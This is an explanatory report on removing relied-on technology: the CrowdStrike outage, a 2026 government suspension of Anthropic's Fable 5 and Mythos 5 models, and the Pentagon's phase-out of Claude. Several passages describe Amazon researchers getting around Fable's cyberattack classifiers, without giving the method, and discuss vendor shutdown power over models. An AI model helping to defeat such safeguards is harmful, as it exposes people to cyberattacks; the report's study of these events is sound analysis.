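Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and everything else on the machine. Running there lets Falcon monitor every program that starts and every file that changes, and makes it harder for attackers to switch off. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

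CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of Falcon. It also updates Falcon 10 to 12 times a day with small content files that describe the latest methods of attack. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, gave that figure at a congressional hearing in September 2024 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mistake that had been in the program since February 2024:

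1. Engineers added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike's tests, and the first four content files for the feature, accepted any value for the 21st input. Falcon therefore never had to look it up, and the mistake had no effect.
3. On 19 July, a new file included a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the file because it also assumed that the program would supply 21.
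4. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list and treated whatever it found there as the address of the missing input. That address did not point to valid memory, so Windows crashed.

A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

Falcon had also saved the file to disk. Falcon's kernel component loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious programs that try to start first. So each time a crashed computer restarted, it loaded Falcon, read the same file and crashed again.

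### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Conditions were close to ideal for a fast withdrawal because the harm was obvious within minutes and CrowdStrike could act without asking a regulator or its customers.

Computers that were off or disconnected throughout those 78 minutes were not affected. The period began just after midnight on the US east coast, when many office computers would have been off, but in the early afternoon in Sydney.

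Computers that had already received the file were much harder to fix. Most crashed before they could go online and download a correction. A technician had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows that does not load Falcon, then delete the file and restart. Unlike the A320's computers, most of these could not be rolled back until someone had repaired them by hand.

Disk encryption slowed the repairs. *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unofficial account of the outage, notes that many of the machines used BitLocker, the Windows encryption system, and that each needed its own recovery key. Technicians could not unlock a disk without this 48-digit number. An organisation that kept its keys on a crashed Windows server had to repair that server first.

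If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours of labour. To finish in ten days, more than 21,000 technicians would have had to work ten hours a day. The 15 minutes is an assumption and excludes travel. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, said at the hearing that rural offices might have waited days for the right technician to arrive.

The true total also depends on how many machines someone had to visit in person. CrowdStrike produced a USB stick that removed the file automatically, but someone still had to plug it in. On 22 July it introduced a method that didn't require anyone to be at the machine, and Meyers said most of the recovery came after that.

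CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers with Falcon online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete after ten days.

These percentages make the recovery look somewhat faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If half the computers had crashed, for example, a figure of 97% would mean that 6% of those were still down.

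### Airlines, hospitals and banks

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were so wide because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, including many that run essential services. In April 2024 its customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) and 43 of the 50 US states.

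PYMNTS's *Trending* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones. These figures can only cover the first day or so, since Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals cancelled surgery, and some emergency call centres stopped working. Banks had trouble processing transactions, and shops closed. The outage also affected US government agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.

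The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). It estimated that a quarter of those companies were affected, which averages about $43 million per affected company. Parametrix published the estimate within a week of the outage, before companies had counted their losses, so it had to model most of them. The estimate also leaves out smaller firms, public services and most of the world outside the United States. The total was therefore probably well above $5.4 billion, but nobody has a reliable figure.

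Customers lost the use of their computers as well as Falcon's protection, so these losses don't measure how much they depended on Falcon. If Falcon had merely stopped working, their computers would have kept running with less protection. The outage also hit everyone who used the same component at the same time. When one airline's systems fail, it can usually move passengers to a rival, but on 19 July several of the rivals had also stopped flying. A fallback that works for one customer may not work if every customer needs it on the same day.

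The failure of an air traffic control system may be a more recent example. On 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped flights across the United States for about five hours. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the control system had caused a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). But five days later, the transportation secretary said the cause was still unclear (Miller, *'We don't have clarity' on what caused FAA groundstop, Duffy says*, 2026).

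### Why Delta took longer than its rivals

United Airlines said late on the first day that most of its systems had recovered, according to CRN's *Microsoft*. Delta was still cancelling large numbers of flights the following week and put its losses at about $500 million.

Delta said that at least half of its computer systems ran on Windows, and that the system that assigns crews to flights was the slowest to recover. Cancellations leave pilots and cabin crew in the wrong places, so by the time Delta had repaired the computers, this system had a huge backlog of changes to process. Delta had aircraft and crews but could not match them quickly enough.

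Mark Green, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, suggested at the hearing that American Airlines fared better because some of its systems were configured differently and kept running. Microsoft's lawyers said that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently failed to modernise its technology. Microsoft and CrowdStrike both said Delta had turned down their offers of help.

Delta was threatening to sue at the time, so both companies had a strong motive to blame the airline. But other airlines that received the same file recovered within a day or two, which is hard to explain unless Delta's own systems slowed its recovery. The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta's treatment of passengers and closed the case in June 2026 (iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*).

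### Staged release

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages. Its own staff used a new version first, then customers who had volunteered, then everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind.

None of this applied to content files, because CrowdStrike regarded them as data, not software. Meyers told the hearing that the faulty file went to all customers in one session. Customers who had deliberately stayed two versions behind received it at the same time as everyone else if their version dated from February 2024 or later. Delta says it had turned off automatic updates from CrowdStrike and got the file anyway.

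CrowdStrike now sends content files out in stages too. Customers can take them early, at general release or later, or refuse them. Staging would probably have prevented most of the damage in July 2024. If the file had gone first to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes came so quickly that CrowdStrike would have noticed them even with a short pause after the first stage.

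But customers who wait are slower to get protection against new attacks. Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice, even when a threat is urgent.

Staged release also works much better for frequent faults than for rare ones. The CrowdStrike file crashed almost every machine that used it, so a small trial would have exposed the problem. MCAS misfired on only two flights in the 737 MAX's first year and a half of service, so a trial on a few aircraft for a few weeks would almost certainly have missed the fault.

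CrowdStrike could have learned this from a competitor, Symantec. At the hearing, Congressman Eric Swalwell described a faulty Symantec update that crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates gradually, moved code out of the kernel and built a way for computers to return automatically to a working state, so the industry had known about all three remedies for 17 years when the CrowdStrike outage happened.

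### Moving security programs out of the kernel

In September 2024, Microsoft invited security companies to a meeting, partly to discuss how to run more of their software outside the Windows kernel. Meyers agreed at the hearing that a crash outside the kernel would normally affect only one application. But he argued that security programs need kernel access to monitor the whole system and stop attackers from disabling them. CrowdStrike had said in August that it would use alternatives to kernel access as Windows added support for them, but that significant work remained.

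Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would give security companies, including CrowdStrike, a preview of a system for running their products outside the kernel. It was also introducing a tool for computers that repeatedly fail to start. The tool lets them go online from a separate recovery environment and download a fix, so a technician may not have to visit them. The tool is more relevant to withdrawal than the kernel change because it would help with faults from any source, including mistakes in Windows itself.

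### What customers did next

Few customers left CrowdStrike. The company reported a gross retention rate of 97% for the quarter after the outage, less than half a percentage point lower than in the previous quarter. This rate is the share of subscription revenue that a company keeps from existing customers, not counting any increase in what they buy.

New business suffered more. CrowdStrike measures it by the increase in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. That increase fell by almost a third, from $223 million in the three months to October 2023 to about $153 million in the same months of 2024, the first full quarter after the outage. The 2024 figure is calculated from CrowdStrike (2025), which reports an increase of $265 million for the same months of 2025, up 73% on a year earlier.

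The slowdown did not last. By January 2026 the net retention rate, which includes additional purchases by existing customers, was 115%, according to marketinference.pages.dev's *CrowdStrike's Fiscal 2026 ARR Hits $5.3B* (2026). In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that its gross and net retention rates had both risen. By the end of October, its recurring revenue was $6.26 billion, 27% more than a year earlier.

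Customers stayed partly because CrowdStrike gave those affected extra products and longer subscriptions, and partly because replacing a security program on thousands of computers is slow and risky. A rival's product would probably have run in the kernel too. Customers may also have reasonably concluded that CrowdStrike was now less likely than its competitors to make this mistake. The retention figures don't show how much each reason mattered, but they do show that a supplier can keep its customers even after a very public failure.

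That hold may soon be stronger, because in November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company, in a deal worth about $43.9 billion (secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026)). In 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, warned that reliance on a few suppliers had allowed one company's error to do so much damage.

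### Who paid

CrowdStrike has paid only a small part of the cost. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report of March 2026, the outage cost the company $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. The total of $177.8 million is about 3% of Parametrix's estimate of losses for the Fortune 500 alone, though it excludes the revenue CrowdStrike gave up through its offers to customers. CrowdStrike's standard contracts limit its liability, so most customers had little prospect of recovering their losses.

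Court rulings had done little to change this by March 2026. In June 2025 a court dismissed a case brought by airline passengers, who appealed. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by investors in January 2026, and they did not appeal. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, and the judge let part of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. The two companies were still gathering evidence in March 2026.

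## The 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic switched off its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers. Less than five hours earlier, the US Commerce Department had told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use them. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic hosted both models, so it could cut off access centrally, without the machine-by-machine repairs that followed the CrowdStrike outage. But Fable had been public for only three days before the shutdown, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

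### From launch to shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few companies an earlier model, Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers had anything similar. The programme began with 12 partners, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). It later grew to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026).

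Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, according to both the company and Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing people close to the matter, that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch.

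Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

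The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to the company for hours early on Friday 12 June and failed to persuade it to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. The models were still running when that deadline passed. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

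### An export licence for every foreign user

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in every country.

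It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff, because US rules treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, seems to have wanted this result. According to a journalist's post reproduced in Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick on the day of the order that the ban meant Anthropic could not make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." An executive order earlier in June had set up only voluntary reviews of new models and gave the government no means of stopping a release, but export law gave it an indirect way to do so.

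The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the concern about those services had a factual basis but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented.

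It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When someone in Canada sends Fable a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only the answer crosses the border. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

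Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives also questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies, in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

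Despite these doubts, Anthropic complied with the order the same evening. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### Was the order justified?

The government gave few reasons in public. The letter contained none, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials also said rival models were not as dangerous as Mythos. At the House hearing in July, Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

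Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic. Weeks earlier, they had learned that it had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes people on the government's side as saying that Anthropic then dismissed Amazon's findings and refused to act. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused, and said Anthropic had cut off the telecommunications company without being threatened.

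Anthropic argued that the reported bypass was narrow and gave users only what they could get elsewhere. It later tested eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and said all of them could reproduce the most advanced result in Amazon's report. It added that no developer can yet prevent every bypass, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside assessments showed unacceptable risks.

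Many security experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Others objected that the order cut off allied governments, a week after the president had insisted in a memorandum that no vendor should be able to cut off the US military.

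Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, compared the order with the grounding of an airliner. He told Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that when the FAA grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two sides contradicted each other about whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and that outsiders had no public evidence to settle it.

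The critics have the stronger argument about this bypass, since weaker models could produce the same results, but that doesn't settle whether Fable was safe to release. Fable and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so the main danger was that someone would eventually defeat Fable's safeguards altogether. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would one day find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of cyberattack skills. A small breach within three days of the launch was some evidence, though not much, about how well the safeguards would hold. Anthropic responded that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a small breach would expose only harmless material.

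A short suspension can be a reasonable precaution while someone checks an answer like that, as the first groundings of the 737 MAX were. Withdrawing a three-day-old product also caused fairly little disruption. But the Commerce Department failed to make this case in writing or state what would end the suspension, which left Anthropic and its customers guessing.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The exemption covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's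 own. Fable was still barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026).

The main change to the product was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than the previous one did.

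Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that it can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much the bypass lets an attacker do, how many tasks it works across, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it.

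It is hard to tell which of these the government demanded. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentions a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining it, and Anthropic describes its promises as a mix of new proposals and work already under way. For nearly two years, the company had let the government test models before release.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards Fable had when the department forced it off the market.

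### What customers used instead

Most customers could return to the models they had been using a week earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Rival companies' models did too. Stamos said that Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also do the security work shown in Amazon's report. The main losses were Fable's ability to carry out long tasks by itself and, for the few customers who had Mythos 5, its skill at searching very large programs for flaws.

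Some security teams also had a closer substitute in an older version of Mythos. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it did not cover earlier versions, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join Glasswing but was told that it would no longer get access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* points out that Anthropic had not explained how it decided who kept the older model.

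Reports differ on whether US government users kept access. Officials and company executives said in mid-June that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, but Defense One reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5. These reports could both be right if some agencies kept Mythos Preview, and one of Defense One's sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

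Bloomberg Government reported that the withdrawal frustrated security companies and interrupted experiments, but it described no customers whose systems had failed. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told its reporter that defenders had only a short time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models, and that the order shortened that time further.

The withdrawal could have delayed many software repairs. Krikorian reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single release of its Firefox browser. But he also gives figures that suggest the 18-day pause did limited harm. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched only 97 of them (6%). These projects already had far more known flaws than they could repair, so a pause in finding new ones probably delayed few repairs. Large companies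 with their own engineers may have lost more.

### How much the case tested

The withdrawal demonstrated strong central control. Besides Anthropic's own services, Fable was available through Amazon's cloud business, which offered it on its own infrastructure (AWS, 2026), and through Google and Microsoft. Yet one letter to one company was enough to remove it from public use worldwide in an evening, whereas grounding the 737 MAX had taken dozens of separate decisions.

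The speed of the withdrawal depended on Anthropic's cooperation and on the government asking only for an end to access. Anthropic kept the weights, and Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that even an unreleased model can be misused inside the company or leak to an adversary. Officials feared that people might misuse Fable, not that it might act harmfully by itself, so the case provides little evidence about withdrawing a misaligned model.

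The withdrawal was also a weak test of how hard it is to remove an entrenched model, because Fable's users had only three days to build anything around it. Airlines had flown the 737 MAX for 22 months before it was grounded. Stamos said it was lucky that the model had been out so briefly. He expected that withdrawing Opus 4.8 instead would have caused serious failures at companies worldwide, because most have no automatic way to switch to another model. Even those that do have rarely tested whether their instructions work on the substitute. This is one expert's forecast, but Delta's slow recovery from the CrowdStrike outage makes it plausible.

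Customers began to think about fallbacks after the withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the episode convinced many businesses, especially in Europe, that they could not safely rely on American models alone for essential work. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

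Many of these businesses were considering open-weight models. The most capable were Chinese, which worried some Western companies, but the models were improving quickly. Four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which Stamos put only a few percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on many programming tasks. A business with its own copy of such a model would cope better if it lost access to a hosted one. But a government could not withdraw that copy by writing to the developer, and Kahn expected that within months an open model would match Mythos's ability to carry out attacks.

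## The order to remove Claude from the US military

Customers had three days to build anything around Fable 5, whereas US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's earlier Claude models since 2024. President Trump told them to stop on 27 February 2026 and gave the military six months to phase Claude out. The military took about seven months, during which it kept using Claude in a war. The order grew out of a contract dispute, and nobody had found a dangerous fault in the model.

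### A dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier. The Pentagon answered that a vendor should have no say over lawful military decisions.

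On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

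After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the military six months to do so (Michigan Public, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026), and on 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026), which put the deadline at 2 September.

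### How the military used Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a March Reuters report published in Air Force Times. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One of these partners, Palantir, makes the Maven Smart System, which gives military users intelligence analysis and helps them target weapons. Reuters also reported that Claude supported US operations in the conflict with Iran and continued to do so after the designation.

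Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, says the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* she describes it as sitting "on top" of existing software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

Anthropic could not have switched Claude Gov off. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company had no back door into its technology once a national security system was running it. Anthropic also could not directly see how the military used the model, and its two restrictions existed only in the contract. The customer therefore had to remove Claude Gov, whereas Anthropic could cut off Fable's users itself.

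### The layers of removal

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that the process was simple.

Replacing what people have built around the model takes longer than replacing the model itself. Maven relied on prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of its software. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. The Pentagon told its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests it had no complete list of its own.

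Any replacement also has to pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Another contractor said only "months". Lauren Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

The last layer is the users, who had learned through trial and error which prompts worked badly with Claude and which of its answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn, who studies people's tendency to rely too much on machines, known as automation bias, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. If she is right, the riskiest time may come just after the new model is installed, when the migration appears complete.

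Estimates of minutes and of 18 months to replace a model may both be right, because they refer to different layers.

### Resistance in March

Many of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. Staff and contractors told Reuters they thought Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

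Others obeyed promptly but had few alternatives to Claude. One official said staff were doing some of Claude's work, such as querying large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

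### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It won an early ruling from Lin in California. The government then withdrew its labels and cleared the way for employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Waiting was a fairly sensible risk for anyone deciding that spring whether to rebuild a workflow.

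In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that nothing in the record gave reason to believe the company would sabotage its model. As evidence, she noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract right after the designation. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling did not require it to keep Claude.

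On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". On this view, a developer has power over a customer even when it cannot interfere with the copy the customer is running, because that copy soon goes out of date.

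On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

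### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

The Pentagon missed the deadline by about a month. In late August, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* reported that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, also put the figure at about 90% and expected to finish by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Both 90% figures are rough, but they may mean that the last tenth went slowly, as the last Takata airbags did.

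Other companies' models replaced Claude, but the switch evidently took longer than signing a contract. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)).

Seven months is still well short of the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. The Pentagon has not published enough to tell whether it hurried its security reviews or whether his estimate was too high for replacing a model in an already approved system.

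There is also little independent evidence about how well the new models work. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had an incentive to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the choice of model.

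It is also unknown what the migration cost the Pentagon, whether errors increased during it, what made up the last tenth, and whether contractors have removed Claude from their internal work. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's models altogether. Michael was talking about classified systems that ran on Claude. Parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Pentagon, were using Mythos 5 until the export-control order in June. In August, Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas.

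The case is much better evidence about entrenchment than the withdrawal of Fable is. It suggests that a large organisation can replace a model it has relied on for more than a year, over the objections of its own staff, if rivals offer something comparable and the old model keeps running until the new one is ready. In an emergency, the Pentagon could not have safely kept the old model running. If someone had discovered in March that Claude was dangerous, commanders would have had to choose between using it in a war and doing without it for weeks or months.

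### NSPM-11 and the vendor's off switch

On 5 June 2026, with the replacement still under way, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions, without the government's knowledge and approval. It isn't entirely clear from the grammar whether the approval condition covers only modifications. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the condition to disabling a system too, so a vendor could presumably still switch one off if the government agreed.

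As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time where national security requires it.

There are good reasons for such a rule. A company could use an off switch as leverage in a contract dispute, and an adversary that broke into the company could use it in a war. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage a vendor with direct access to its customers' computers can do by accident.

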